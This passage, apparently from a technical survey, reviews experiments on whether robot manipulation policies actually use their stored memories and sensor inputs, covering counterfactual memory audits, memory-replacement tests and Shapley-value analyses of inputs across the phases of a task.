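The extra training lowered the success rate more than the contents of the memory bank did. With an empty bank, the original policy succeeded in 41.4% of runs, 23 points more than the retrained one. One possible cause is that the demonstrations contained about 12 to 20 frames, while the robot's own runs lasted about 60 to 90 steps. Another is that the training memories came from expert movements, whereas the robot later had to read memories of its own mistakes. Luo and colleagues did not test these explanations.

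### ChainBench and the value of a correct record

The robot did not clearly need the stored fact in any of these learned-bank experiments. Luo and colleagues designed ChainBench, which uses LIBERO scenes, to require it. In an early episode of each chain, the robot sees which drawer holds an object. Later episodes in the same scene add distracting records, and in about half the chains the object's location changes. At the end, the robot sees only closed drawers and must choose one of two. A frozen π0.5 policy then carries out the choice.

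The table gives the results for 202 chains, with the choice of drawer scored separately from the arm's success.

| Information available | Right drawer chosen | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled records | 51.5% | 38.6% |
| The first location, ignoring updates | 52.0% | 39.1% |
| Full memory | 100% | 74.3% |
| Correct answer supplied | 100% | 74.3% |

Without memory, the agent chose the right drawer 53.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With full memory, it always chose the right drawer, and task success rose by 35.2 points to 74.3%. The remaining failures came from the arm's movements. If the arm succeeds at the same rate whenever the drawer is right, we would expect a success rate of 0.530 × 74.3% ≈ 39.4% without memory, which is very close to the observed 39.1%.

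The last two rows have identical success rates by construction. For each chain, the experimenters recorded the arm once for each drawer and reused those two recordings in every condition, so conditions that choose the same drawer always get the same result.

Luo and colleagues also tested the swaps on the choice of drawer in 401 chains. The tiny numerical change and the same-fact swap changed no choices, and the different-fact swap changed all 401, so θ was 100 points. This shows the method can detect the use of a stored fact when the effect is strong. But a fixed script made these choices by comparing image features, so the result doesn't show whether a learned policy would use the fact.

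They did not repeat the swaps to measure their effect on the arm's success, because rerunning the same instructions changed about 27% of outcomes. An effect of the stored fact would have been hard to separate from that variation.

The full-memory result also depended on having the right record available. The experimenters set the memory to keep the latest record, whereas a working robot would have to decide which records to keep. In a related comparison of 403 chains, the script had to search a store that also contained distracting records. It chose the right drawer 5.7 points more often than with no memory, and the 95% interval, from −0.7 to 12.2 points, includes zero. The advantage was 48.9 points when the latest record was selected in advance and an additional check confirmed that a relevant record was present.

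## Giving a robot two different pasts and the same present

A robot takes a block from one of two trays, puts it in the middle of the table and presses a button. It must then return the block to its original tray. Both trays are now empty and look the same to the cameras, so the right one can be known only from memory, as with the closed drawers in ChainBench. In ChainBench a fixed script chose the drawer, but here a trained policy has to choose the tray.

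*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) uses this case to introduce the Counterfactual Memory Audit. The audit gives one policy two different pasts and exactly the same present, then checks whether each past leads to the correct movement for that past. The flip rates in Luo and colleagues' protocol count how often changing the memory alters success. The audit also measures whether the decision changed in the right direction.

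### The procedure

The simulated tasks come from *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to require memory. In one task, Put Back Block, a block starts on one of four mats. The instruction, which *Memory Without Curation* (2026) reproduces, is to return the block to its original position, and it does not name the mat.

The benchmark's own policy, Mem-0, has a memory bank with two parts. The anchor holds the features of the first image, in which the block is still on its original mat, and a sliding window holds those of the 30 most recent images. Removing the anchor lowered Mem-0's success from 90% to 35% on Put Back Block and from 67% to 15% on Swap Blocks, where the robot exchanges two blocks. Mem-0 evidently relies on the anchor, but these figures don't show whether it uses the anchor to identify the right mat.

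The audit tests one moment at a time:

1. Create two histories from the task's own movements, for example one in which the block starts on mat A and one in which it starts on mat B.
2. Let the policy update its memory in the normal way during each history, which gives memories M₀ and M₁.
3. Bring both histories to the same present X, and verify that the images, proprioception, instruction and internal clocks are identical. Discard the pair if any of them differ.
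4. Query the frozen policy once with each memory, using the same random numbers, and save both actions.
5. Score each saved action in two "worlds", one in which A is the correct mat and one in which B is.

For memory m and random seed ξ, the saved action chunk is

A_m = π(X, M_m; ξ), with m = 0 or 1

Any difference between A₀ and A₁ must come from the memory, because everything else is the same. The second step also avoids a problem with scrambled memories, which may disrupt a policy simply because they are unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues decide which pairs to keep before they look at the actions, so they can't select pairs that favour a particular result.

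### Four measures

Sensitivity is the average size of the difference between the two actions. For a chunk of K actions with d numbers each,

S = average of ‖A₀ − A₁‖ / √(K·d)

S has no direction. It can be large even if the robot heads for the same mat with both memories.

To measure correct choice, the evaluator compares how far the block moves towards each mat during the chunk. The score Y_w(A) is +1 if action A favours the mat that is correct in world w, −1 if it favours the other one, and 0 if the difference is too small to decide. The threshold is 5% of the distance between the mats. Each memory counts only in the world it matches:

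F = average of ½[Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁)]

F is 1 if every choice is correct. It is 0 if the policy goes to the same mat regardless of what is in its memory, because that mat is correct in one world and wrong in the other.

Matched-world value measures how much physical progress the robot gains from having the right memory instead of the wrong one. If V_w(A) is the progress towards the correct mat in world w, then

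U = average of ½[V₀(A₀) − V₀(A₁) + V₁(A₁) − V₁(A₀)]

Suppose mat 0 is on the left, mat 1 is on the right, and leftward movement counts as positive progress in world 0 and negative progress in world 1. The robot moves the block 0.3 units to the left with the left memory and 0.2 units with the right memory. Then U = ½[0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3] = 0.1. U is positive because the right memory weakened the leftward movement, but the robot still chose the left mat both times, so F = 0.

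A pair is fully reliable if both memories lead to the correct choice with every random seed. This measure shows when failures always occur in the same pairs, which an average can hide.

In *Chameleon*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had already swapped and removed a policy's stored traces and scored its choices. Zhang and colleagues add the exact match of the present, matched-world value and reliability per pair. They also checked their scoring with a controller that was told the correct mat. The controller scored F = 1 in 48 pairs, as it should.

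### Different actions, same choice

The audit of Mem-0 covered two decisions. In Put Back, the robot has to choose which mat to put the block on. In Swap, it has to exchange two identical blocks using three trays that can each hold one block. The audited decision comes late in the exchange, when the robot has lifted one block and two trays are empty. The correct tray depends on the earlier moves.

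| Measure | Put Back, 64 pairs | Later Swap decision, 24 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Sensitivity, S | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Signed choice score, F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Matched-world value, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 | 0 |

Sensitivity is almost the same for the two decisions, although memory often guided the choice in Put Back and never did in Swap. In all 24 Swap pairs, Mem-0 moved somewhat differently with the two memories but headed for the same tray. An experimenter who measured only the change in action would have concluded that Mem-0 used memory equally well in both tasks.

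In Put Back, each pair involves six decisions, one for each combination of two memories and three random seeds. If each decision had an independent 72.9% chance of being correct, about ten of the 64 pairs (15%) would be fully reliable. The actual number is 20, so the errors are concentrated in certain pairs. Most of the errors involve one mat, for which Mem-0 chose correctly only 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% for the other three.

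These percentages are consistent with 96 decisions per mat, which would put the difficult mat in half of the pairs. With 11 correct decisions for that mat, at most three of those 32 pairs could be fully reliable, so at least 17 of the 20 reliable pairs must come from the other half. Mem-0 therefore seems to use its memory fairly well for three mats and badly for the fourth. Zhang and colleagues did not move the mats, so they can't tell whether the fourth mat's location causes the problem.

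Before the audit, Mem-0 had succeeded in 20 of 20 ordinary Put Back runs and 19 of 20 ordinary Swap runs. A wrong movement in one chunk does not necessarily ruin a run, because the robot queries the policy again and can change course. The constructed situations may also lack cues that the policy uses in ordinary runs. Zhang and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the 24 Swap pairs in ordinary runs, so Mem-0's complete failure on those pairs may not reflect how it normally chooses a tray.

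Decisions of the audited type also occur without intervention. A detector found 86 such decisions in 96 ordinary runs. The robot's movement matched its history in 52 of them, contradicted it in 12 and was ambiguous in 22.

### Replacing the history during an ordinary run

Zhang and colleagues next intervened in ordinary Put Back runs. At a predetermined event, they replaced the robot's stored history with one from a run in which the block had started on a different mat, then let the robot continue to the end. As a control, they rebuilt the robot's own history in the same way.

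The experiment tested Mem-0 and a second policy with a different kind of memory. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) describes the second policy's memory as consisting of views of the initial scene, the two most recent keyframes, and earlier keyframes that mark completed steps. Each policy ran 48 continuations per condition.

| Stored history | Mem-0: success | BridgeVLA++: success | Headed for the other run's mat |
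|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own, rebuilt | 47 of 48 | 48 of 48 | – |
| From a run with a different mat | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 for each policy |

Every robot with a replaced history took the block to the mat where the other run had started. This is much stronger evidence that a learned policy uses stored content than Luo and colleagues found with colours, where changing the remembered colour flipped hardly more outcomes than keeping it. In a separate test, the experimenters cleared Mem-0's memory instead, and it succeeded in only 5 or 6 of 24 runs. Guessing among four mats would give about the same result, so replacing the history did more than disrupt the policy.

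The perfect score is compatible with the 20 reliable pairs out of 64 because the audit scores one action chunk, whereas the replacement test follows the robot until it commits to a mat. In one group of Mem-0 runs, the first chunk after an early replacement never favoured either mat, yet all 24 robots in each condition later went to the mat in their memory. When the replacement came after the robot had grasped the block in the centre, 21 of 24 first chunks already pointed to the correct mat.

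BridgeVLA++ shows the same timing effect. All 96 of its outcomes in the constructed audit were ambiguous, but in ordinary runs it followed the replaced history every time. An ambiguous audit result can therefore mean that the experimenter measured too early.

### Restoring the anchor

If Mem-0 needs its anchor to complete a swap, putting a lost anchor back should restore some of its success. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 36 Swap runs. They cleared the entire memory bank, let the robot carry on for 30 or 90 commands and then restored either the anchor alone or the full bank.

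| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Memory never cleared | 26 of 36 |
| Cleared, nothing restored | 6 of 36 |
| Cleared, anchor restored | 20 of 36 |
| Cleared, full bank restored | 20 of 36 |

Restoring the anchor led to 14 more successful runs, an increase of 38.9 percentage points (95% interval 27.8 to 50.0). The anchor takes up only 4,096 bytes (2,048 numbers of two bytes each), while the full bank of 31 such entries takes up 126,976 bytes.

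The anchor and the full bank produced identical movements because the robot had refilled its window with new images by the time of the restoration, leaving no difference between the two conditions. The equal results therefore don't mean that the recent images are useless.

Without restoration, Mem-0 stores the next image it receives after the clearing as its new anchor, so it uses a scene from the middle of the task as the starting arrangement. Some of the 20 lost successes may therefore come from false rather than missing information, as with the frozen proprioceptive readings in *DeRail*. The anchor matters for completing a swap, even though the choice of tray at the audited moment did not depend on the memory.

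### Histories that should make no difference

A policy could pass the audit for the wrong reason if its choice depended on some incidental difference between the two histories. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues gave the robot one of two mirror-image detours on the way to the present. Both had the same number of memory updates and ended in the same scene. Across 48 Put Back pairs, the robot chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other.

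A small experiment can miss a real effect, so a small difference alone would not prove that the detour is irrelevant. The test therefore required the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie within limits set in advance, ten percentage points for correct choice and 0.05 for matched-world value. Both intervals met this requirement, but the result covers only these two detours.

Because both detours had the same number of memory updates, this control could not detect a policy that uses its memory as a clock. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) found such a policy. The policy's memory keeps 32 time-stamped images sampled evenly over the run. In the simulated task PickXtimes, the robot has to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button.

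Normally the robot succeeded in 47 of 50 runs. When the experimenters made it stand still twice for five seconds, it succeeded in only 16, and almost all the failures happened because it pressed the button too early. They then repeated the pauses but kept the images of them out of memory and stopped the time stamps from advancing. The number of successes returned to within three of the normal level, so the pauses had caused the failures through the robot's memory.

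Another test changed only the time stamps. With a clock running 1.5 times too fast, success fell to 18 of 50 runs, and the robot pressed too early in every failed run. With a clock at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions. Elapsed time was a useful shortcut in training because it alone predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time. A policy trained without time stamps still succeeded in only 21 of 50 runs with pauses, because images of the pauses took up places in its memory.

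Not every memory policy seems to count this way. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a policy that receives up to a minute of past video. Masking one completed pick in PickXtimes lowered the policy's count by one, and the robot made an extra pick. Masking a stretch of video without a pick changed nothing. But the paper gives no success rates for these examples, and the experiment did not add pauses. Running the audit with two histories that contain the same events but differ in duration would test for this shortcut directly.

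### The audit on a physical robot

Zhang and colleagues retrained Mem-0 for a physical two-armed robot and repeated the audit with Put Back and a second task, Repick, in which the correct object depends on an earlier event. Each task had eight pairs of histories and 32 runs.

The robot chose the correct target in 6 runs of Put Back and 8 of Repick, and the wrong target in 6 runs of each. In more than half of the runs, it made no recognizable choice. It completed nine Put Back movements, five of them at the wrong target. No pair in either task was correct in all four runs.

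The robot made correct and wrong choices about equally often, so there is no sign that memory guided it. However, it may have failed mainly because it could barely do the tasks. Changing the random seed moved the planned joint positions about nine times as much as swapping the memory did (0.0674 against 0.0076 radians). Repeating a run with the same saved opening movements did not reproduce its direction. The operators also labelled the outcomes themselves and may have known the conditions. The simulated results are therefore much better evidence about Mem-0's use of memory.

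### When the past repeats the present

In Put Back, the current image doesn't help the robot choose a mat. At most moments in a robot's work, though, the current image is enough to choose the next movement. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studied what policies do with past images at such moments.

They tested three frozen models: two sizes of Octo, which receives the previous and current images, and CronusVLA, which compresses each image into one feature vector for its action generator. The data were 250 pairs of neighbouring images from real-robot recordings. They compared only the actions the models predicted, without running them on a robot.

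First, they trained probes to reconstruct the previous image s_{t−1} from the activations h that the model computes for it. The score R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average image. They then subtracted ŝ, the part of the previous image that the current one already predicts, and tried to reconstruct the rest:

A₁ = R² for predicting s_{t−1} from h

A₄ = R² for predicting s_{t−1} − ŝ from h

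| Model | Previous image, A₁ | What only the previous image shows, A₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-Small | 0.389 | 0.019 |
| Octo-Base | 0.362 | 0.015 |
| CronusVLA | 0.142 | −0.011 |

Liao and Cao conclude that the stored past is almost entirely a copy of the present. They tried 81 versions of the probe to find the highest A₄ for Octo, so a single bad choice of probe can't explain the low value. But even the best probe explained only 39% of the variation in an image that Octo-Small had just received, so it may have missed much of what the network encoded, including small differences between neighbouring images. Even differences of a few pixels can matter for the action, for instance if they show which way an object is moving.

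To test whether the model uses information about the previous image, and not just whether its activations contain it, the researchers replaced the activations for that image with those from another recording, a form of activation patching. They measured how far the predicted action moved and subtracted the change that random numbers alone produce. The table gives the results for Octo-Small with the current image intact and with it blacked out.

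| Layer at which they replaced the past | Current image intact | Current image black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | +0.054 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.005 |

The past had more influence when the current image was black, but only if the replacement happened early in the network. Blurring or partly covering the current image did not significantly increase the past's influence. Liao and Cao therefore describe Octo's past image as a fallback that affects the action only when the current image is almost completely lost.

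Their own measurements support a weaker claim. Replacing the past at the first layer moved the action by 0.356 when the current image was intact, about three quarters as much as when it was blacked out. The past therefore influences the action even without a blackout, though the blackout strengthens that influence. The influence may not be useful, because a past image from another recording contradicts the current one and might simply disrupt the network.

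CronusVLA's reliance on the past, by contrast, fell during the blackout, from 0.050 to 0.036. Liao and Cao call this pattern "standing use" because the past contributes routinely instead of serving as a backup. The models' designs may explain the difference. CronusVLA's action generator receives the features of past images directly, while Octo mixes past and present images in the same layers. With only these two designs, we can't tell which aspect of the design matters.

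Liao and Cao also tested whether a past from another recording could steer the action. CronusVLA's action moved towards the one from that recording, with a score of 0.167 compared with a random control. Octo showed a smaller shift of 0.069. Giving Octo its own previous image again during a blackout did not repair its action, but this test may have added nothing new, because the blackout affected only the current image and Octo already had the previous one.

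### Why both results can be true

The entropy bound from the discussion of language also applies to memory. If M is the remembered fact and X the present, memory can add at most H(M | X) bits of information about the correct action.

At the moment of choice in Put Back, X doesn't show which of the four mats is right. If the mats are equally likely, H(M | X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the policy can't choose reliably without its memory. In most of Liao and Cao's recordings, the current image nearly determines the correct action, so the past adds almost nothing. They found only 3 of 250 pairs in which something had naturally hidden much of the current scene.

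The memories also cover different periods. Octo's memory is the image just before the current one, which usually shows nearly the same scene. Mem-0's anchor comes from the start of the run, when the block was still on its mat. If Octo attempted Put Back, both its images would show empty mats by the time it had to choose, so even perfect use of the earlier image would not help.

Training probably widens the difference. A policy gains little from learning to use the past if it imitates recordings in which the present is enough to choose the next action, while Mem-0 learned from tasks that require the past. Liao and Cao predict that a memory module trained on the same data will also mostly repeat what the current image shows, unless its training objective explicitly rewards information that the image lacks. In Gong's experiment, the policy apparently learned to ignore its memory even though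 the tasks included ambiguous views, which suggests that such tasks may not be enough to teach a policy to use its memory.

One could test this explanation by swapping Mem-0's memory at two moments of the same Put Back run, once while the arm reaches for the button and once while it holds the block above the centre. The swap should hardly affect the reach, because the button is visible, but it should change where the arm takes the block.

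## When each input matters during a task, and how inputs combine

A robot may need its cameras to find a cup and its joint readings to close the gripper around it. Replacing an input for a whole run doesn't show when the robot needed it. Replacing one input at a time can also give misleading results when two inputs contain the same information, or when neither is useful without the other.

### Why replacing one input at a time can fail

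Suppose a robot arm has to lift a block and can do so with either of its two cameras alone. Let V(S) be its success rate when it receives the true inputs in the set S and replacements for the rest. Game theorists call S a coalition.

| True inputs | Success rate, V |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Outside camera only | 1 |
| Wrist camera only | 1 |
| Both cameras | 1 |

The robot fails every time when both cameras' images are replaced. Replacing only the outside camera's images lowers V by V(both) − V(wrist) = 1 − 1 = 0, and replacing only the wrist camera's images doesn't lower it either. An experimenter who replaced only one camera's images at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't need its cameras.

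The Shapley value avoids this error by averaging an input's effect over different sets of the other inputs. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes it as a random process. We start with no true inputs, restore them one by one in random order and credit each input with the change in success when we restore it. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. Here, whichever camera we restore first raises success from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

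The interaction between inputs A and B compares their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

I = V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(none)

For the two cameras, I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The negative sign means that the cameras together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, because each can replace the other.

Now suppose there are many objects on the table. The image shows where they are, and the instruction specifies which one to fetch. Unless it guesses correctly, the robot needs both inputs.

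| True inputs | Success rate, V |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Image only | 0 |
| Instruction only | 0 |
| Image and instruction | 1 |

Replacing either input now lowers the success rate by 1 − 0 = 1. The two drops add up to 2, although the success rate was only 1 to begin with. The input added second accounts for the whole gain, so each Shapley value is again 1/2. The interaction is I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

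Shapley values always add up to V(all) − V(none), which is 1 in both examples. They divide the success among the inputs but do not show whether the inputs can replace each other, so we also need the interaction. But adding it to the Shapley values would give 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0 for the cameras and 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2 for the image and instruction, instead of 1. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this a critical caveat of the usual Shapley interaction index. Dhamdhere and colleagues restore the correct total by crediting each input only with what it achieves alone, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the cameras and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for the image and instruction.

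The scores also depend on how the experimenter divides the inputs. Suppose the block never moves, so the arm can also lift it using proprioception alone. If the two cameras count as one input, vision and proprioception each get 1/2. If they count separately, all three inputs get 1/3 and vision's total rises to 2/3, although the policy hasn't changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that duplicated inputs cause this problem in general.

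A policy may fail when only one of its sensors is intact, even if each of several sensors carries the relevant signal. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) calls this "single-modality insufficiency". The policy's success rates would resemble the second table, even though the information in its sensors would suggest the first.

### Dividing a run into phases and inputs

IMPACT-VLA, the method that Kim and Park introduced, calculates Shapley values for each input in each part of a run:

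1. Run the policy with all its true inputs and record a successful run as the reference.
2. Divide this run into phases at the moments when the robot's movement changes.
3. Combine each phase with each input to form blocks, such as "wrist camera in phase 2".
4. Put the blocks in a random order and run the task with every block replaced.
5. Restore one more block and run the whole task again from the same starting state. Repeat until all blocks are intact, crediting each block with the change in success when it was restored.
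6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 128 random orders and average the credits.

To find the phases, they examine each component of the action separately, such as sideways movement or the gripper command. They divide its values by their standard deviation over the run and compare the averages before and after a possible boundary:

C = √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) · |average before − average after|

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of steps on each side of the boundary, which counts if C is above 5. For example, if a component stays at −1 for 16 steps and then at +1 for 16 steps, C = √(256/32) × 2 ≈ 5.7, so the boundary counts. With only eight steps on each side, C would be 4, so it would not.

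OpenVLA-OFT, the policy in these experiments, receives new inputs only every eight steps, so each phase boundary moves to the nearest query, for example from step 45 to step 48. The 30 tasks had between three and six phases, most often five. With four inputs (the outside camera, wrist camera, proprioception and instruction), five phases give 20 blocks.

Each random order then needs 21 runs, from no intact blocks to all 20, so 128 orders need 2,688 runs. Testing every coalition once would take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs. Kim and Park checked the shortcut on artificial problems with known Shapley values and found an average error below 0.03. This is accurate enough to identify a block that matters a great deal, but not to reliably rank blocks with similar values, because the values of 20 blocks add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.05.

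The phase boundaries stay at the same times in every altered run. If the robot reaches a bowl more slowly without its wrist camera, the phase that contained the grasp in the reference run may begin while the arm is still moving toward the bowl. A block therefore refers to a period of time, which may not contain the same behaviour as in the reference run.

### Which inputs mattered when

Kim and Park applied the method to the ten tasks in each of three LIBERO suites. The inputs that contributed prominently differed between the suites.

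| Suite | Early in the run | Later in the run |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Wrist camera | Proprioception |
| LIBERO-Object | Wrist camera | Outside camera |
| LIBERO-Goal | Instruction | Wrist camera and proprioception |

The result for LIBERO-Goal fits the finding in *DeRail* that a new instruction redirects the arm less often the later it arrives.

The input with the highest Shapley value changed between neighbouring phases at least once in 25 of the 30 tasks. Inputs with equal values shared first place. Of 92 changes in the leading input or group of inputs, only 37 replaced all the leaders, and the other 55 kept at least one. Some changes may also be due to estimation error, since a small error can reverse the order of two similar values. Kim and Park do not report how many changes they would expect by chance.

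They repeated the analysis with the four kinds of image replacement described earlier. Spearman's rank correlation between the scores ranged from 0.734 to 0.816 for pairs of replacements. The three highest-ranked blocks overlapped by 85.7% to 93.3%.

Which blocks ranked as most important therefore depended little on how the experimenters hid the images. However, only the image replacements seem to have varied. For the other half of the blocks, the experimenters apparently always replaced proprioception with an average state and the instruction with an empty string. The agreement doesn't show that the replacements in *DeRail*, "remain still" or a frozen arm reading, would give the same ranking.

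### Whether the rankings predict failure

If a ranking is correct, replacing its highest-ranked blocks should make the robot fail, and keeping only those blocks should preserve some of its success. Kim and Park tested both predictions with the top one to five blocks. A better ranking has a higher deletion score, which summarizes how much success the robot lost when they replaced those blocks, and a higher insertion score, which summarizes how much success it achieved when they replaced everything else.

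| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within one phase at a time | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success after replacing one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA clearly did better on both tests than ranking blocks by how much they changed the next action. So the input that changes a movement most is not always the one that success depends on.

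The comparison with replacing one block at a time is less favourable. The two methods showed no clear difference on deletion, so the simpler test is about as good at finding inputs whose loss makes the robot fail. It also needs far fewer runs, and would take 320 for 20 blocks with 16 repetitions of each replacement.

IMPACT-VLA's advantage is on insertion. When two blocks can substitute for each other, replacing only one doesn't reduce performance, so the simpler test ranks both near the bottom. A robot that keeps only the highest-ranked blocks may then lack both. Shapley values give such blocks some credit. Even so, an insertion score of 0.104 means the robot rarely succeeded with up to five intact blocks.

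Calculating Shapley values within one phase at a time, with all other phases intact, gave scores similar to those of the full method, and the intervals for the differences included zero. These tests therefore provide little evidence that a ranking has to consider combinations of inputs from different phases.

Dividing the run into phases helped slightly in another test, where Kim and Park replaced the single most important input. Success fell by 91.5 points when they chose that input without phases, 93.1 with equal-length phases and 94.8 with phases based on changes in movement.

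### Losing an input early in the run

To study how phases affect each other, Kim and Park calculated the interaction between every early block and every later one. They averaged each interaction over 32 random selections of the other blocks, because two inputs might replace each other only when a third is available. The strongest positive interaction was between the early wrist camera and later proprioception. A good early view may bring the gripper to a position where proprioception is useful, though the interaction alone doesn't establish this.

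They found 1,046 pairs with a negative interaction. Restoring the later block raised success by an average of 2.5 points when the early block was intact and 8.2 points, about 3.3 times as much, when it was replaced.

This increase looks like evidence that later inputs compensate for early losses, but it follows from the way the pairs were selected. We can rearrange the interaction as

I = (gain from the later block with the early block intact) − (gain from the later block with the early block replaced)

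Any pair with a negative interaction must therefore show a larger gain after the early loss. The average interaction is 0.025 − 0.082 = −0.057, and some of the 1,046 values may have been negative only by chance.

Kim and Park provide better evidence by retesting 150 selected pairs with new combinations of the other blocks. The 52 pairs that had seemed complementary had an average interaction of +0.182 (95% interval 0.136 to 0.226), and 60 control pairs averaged +0.006. The 38 pairs that had seemed redundant averaged −0.066 (−0.106 to −0.029). So some later inputs do compensate, but the effect is modest even among these pairs, which include the most negative pair from each task.

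They also distinguish two kinds of recovery. In behavioural recovery, the later input brings the arm back towards its path in the reference run. In functional recovery, the later input raises success after the early loss, and by more than it would have done otherwise. To measure the second kind, they calculate

F = [V(without early) − V(without either)] − [V(all) − V(without later)]

Suppose the robot succeeds in 100% of runs with all inputs, 90% without the later block, 80% without the early block and 30% without either. Removing the later block lowers success by 80 − 30 = 50 points when the early block is also missing, but by only 100 − 90 = 10 points when the early block is present, so F is 40 points.

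The next table shows how often each kind of recovery occurred among pairs where the early loss had moved the arm off its path before the later block began.

| Pairs | Behavioural recovery | Functional recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Redundant | 22.9% | 81.3% |
| Control | 50.0% | 18.8% |

The 81.3% is unsurprising because F is the interaction with its sign reversed, measured with all other blocks intact, and Kim and Park acknowledge that it is not an independent finding. The difference between recovering task success and returning to the original path is more informative. In 62.5% of redundant cases, the later input helped the robot succeed without bringing it back to its original path, while half the control pairs showed a return to the path. An experimenter therefore can't infer from the arm's path alone that a later input has compensated for an earlier loss.

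However, the comparison uses the arm's positions at the same time in both runs, so a robot that makes the same movement two seconds late would count as being off its path. Some of the apparently new paths may therefore only be delays.

All these results come from OpenVLA-OFT in one simulator, with one starting state and one successful reference run per task. Another successful run might have different phases. The method also can't yet explain runs that fail with all inputs intact, because the phases are defined from a successful run. Testing on a physical robot would also be slow. At one minute per run, the 2,688 runs for one task and one kind of replacement would take about 45 hours, before any tests of interaction.

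### When the arm's reading adds to the images

Proprioception became important late in many LIBERO-Spatial runs, but cameras often show the arm too. Zhao and colleagues retrained π0.5 without proprioception to test whether it adds anything to the camera images.

They used 45 short tasks in a simulated kitchen, with 50 runs per task, and tried five ways of giving the reading to the network. The table shows success rates for four of them.

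| Tasks | No reading | As text in the prompt | As a vector in the vision-language model | As a vector in the action generator | Through a separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 61.7% | 68.7% | 63.2% | 61.7% | 61.6% |
| Doors, drawers and similar | 62.7% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Knobs and switches | 39.5% | 40.3% | 38.3% | 39.6% | 42.8% |
| All 45 tasks | 54.6% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 55.7% | 57.6% |

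The average gains were small. Only the 3.1-point gain from the text version had a 95% interval that excluded zero (0.2 to 6.1 points). The best method differed between the three groups of tasks, but this finding is tentative because each result comes from a single training run.

Recent readings helped more than the current one in 20 longer tasks, each with two or three steps. The policy succeeded in 28.4% of runs without a reading, 28.2% when the action generator received the current reading, and 39.0% when it received the last eight. To check whether the extra input positions explained the gain, Zhao and colleagues trained another version with eight copies of the current reading. It succeeded in 30.8% of runs, so the changes between readings must have been useful. Much longer histories reduced success, especially with knobs and switches.

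In one of these tasks, preparing toast, the robot had to place two items and then close a cabinet. The policy with one reading placed both items in 64% of 50 runs and the policy with eight readings in 68%, but they closed the cabinet in 30% and 56%. Zhao and colleagues then took the eight-reading policy and, at single queries, replaced its history with copies of the current reading. The predicted action changed by an average of 0.198 in the middle of a step and 1.033 at the boundary between steps, so the policy was about five times as sensitive to its recent history at the boundary. They did not execute the altered actions, so this test doesn't show how much success depended on the history at those moments.

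The readings in this study also included the position of the robot's base in the room, so some of the benefit may come from knowing where the robot is rather than the position of its arm.

In other experiments, adding the proprioceptive reading made robots perform worse. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with and without the reading on eight simulated tasks with varying object positions. Policies given only images succeeded in 72.6% of runs on average. Policies that also received the reading succeeded in 62.8% and did worse on every task.

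To find out when the second design failed, they ran an image-only policy on an assembly task and handed control to the second design for ten steps. The handover clearly reduced success when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together, but hardly affected it while the arm moved steadily forward. Because this swaps whole policies, it can't isolate the effect of the reading, but it shows which moments were difficult for the policy that had it.

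Lu and colleagues argue that the reading is so easy to learn from that the network learns less from its images. They tested this by weakening the training updates for the part of the network that processes the reading, especially around changes in movement. Average success rose to 80.7%, higher than that of the image-only policies. The reading did contain useful information, but ordinary training had apparently led the network to use it where the task required the images.

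A policy can do without the proprioceptive reading if the cameras show everything relevant. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) tested physical robots with two wide-angle wrist cameras and movements defined relative to the gripper's current position. Such a robot can move towards an object without data on where its arm is in the room. Removing the reading raised average success from 0% to 85% in tests at new heights and from 6% to 64% in tests with horizontal changes. According to the paper, policies with the reading did worse because they had overfitted to the trajectories in their training data.

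By contrast, the small policy that Chen and colleagues tested on LIBERO did much worse without the reading. They tentatively suggest that the reading helped mainly by presenting clearly what the network would otherwise have to extract from pixels, and less by adding information. Replacing the images and the reading, separately and together, in a policy trained with both would show whether that policy can use one in place of the other.

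## Intervening on how inputs travel through the network

An instruction can reach the robot's action directly or through the network's representation of the image, as the tests with moved objects showed for π0.5. Replacing the instruction at the input removes it from both routes at once, so the test shows whether the instruction matters but not how it reaches the action.

Experimenters can separate the routes that inputs take through the network by intervening inside it. In attention knockout, they block one group of tokens from attending to another. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another.

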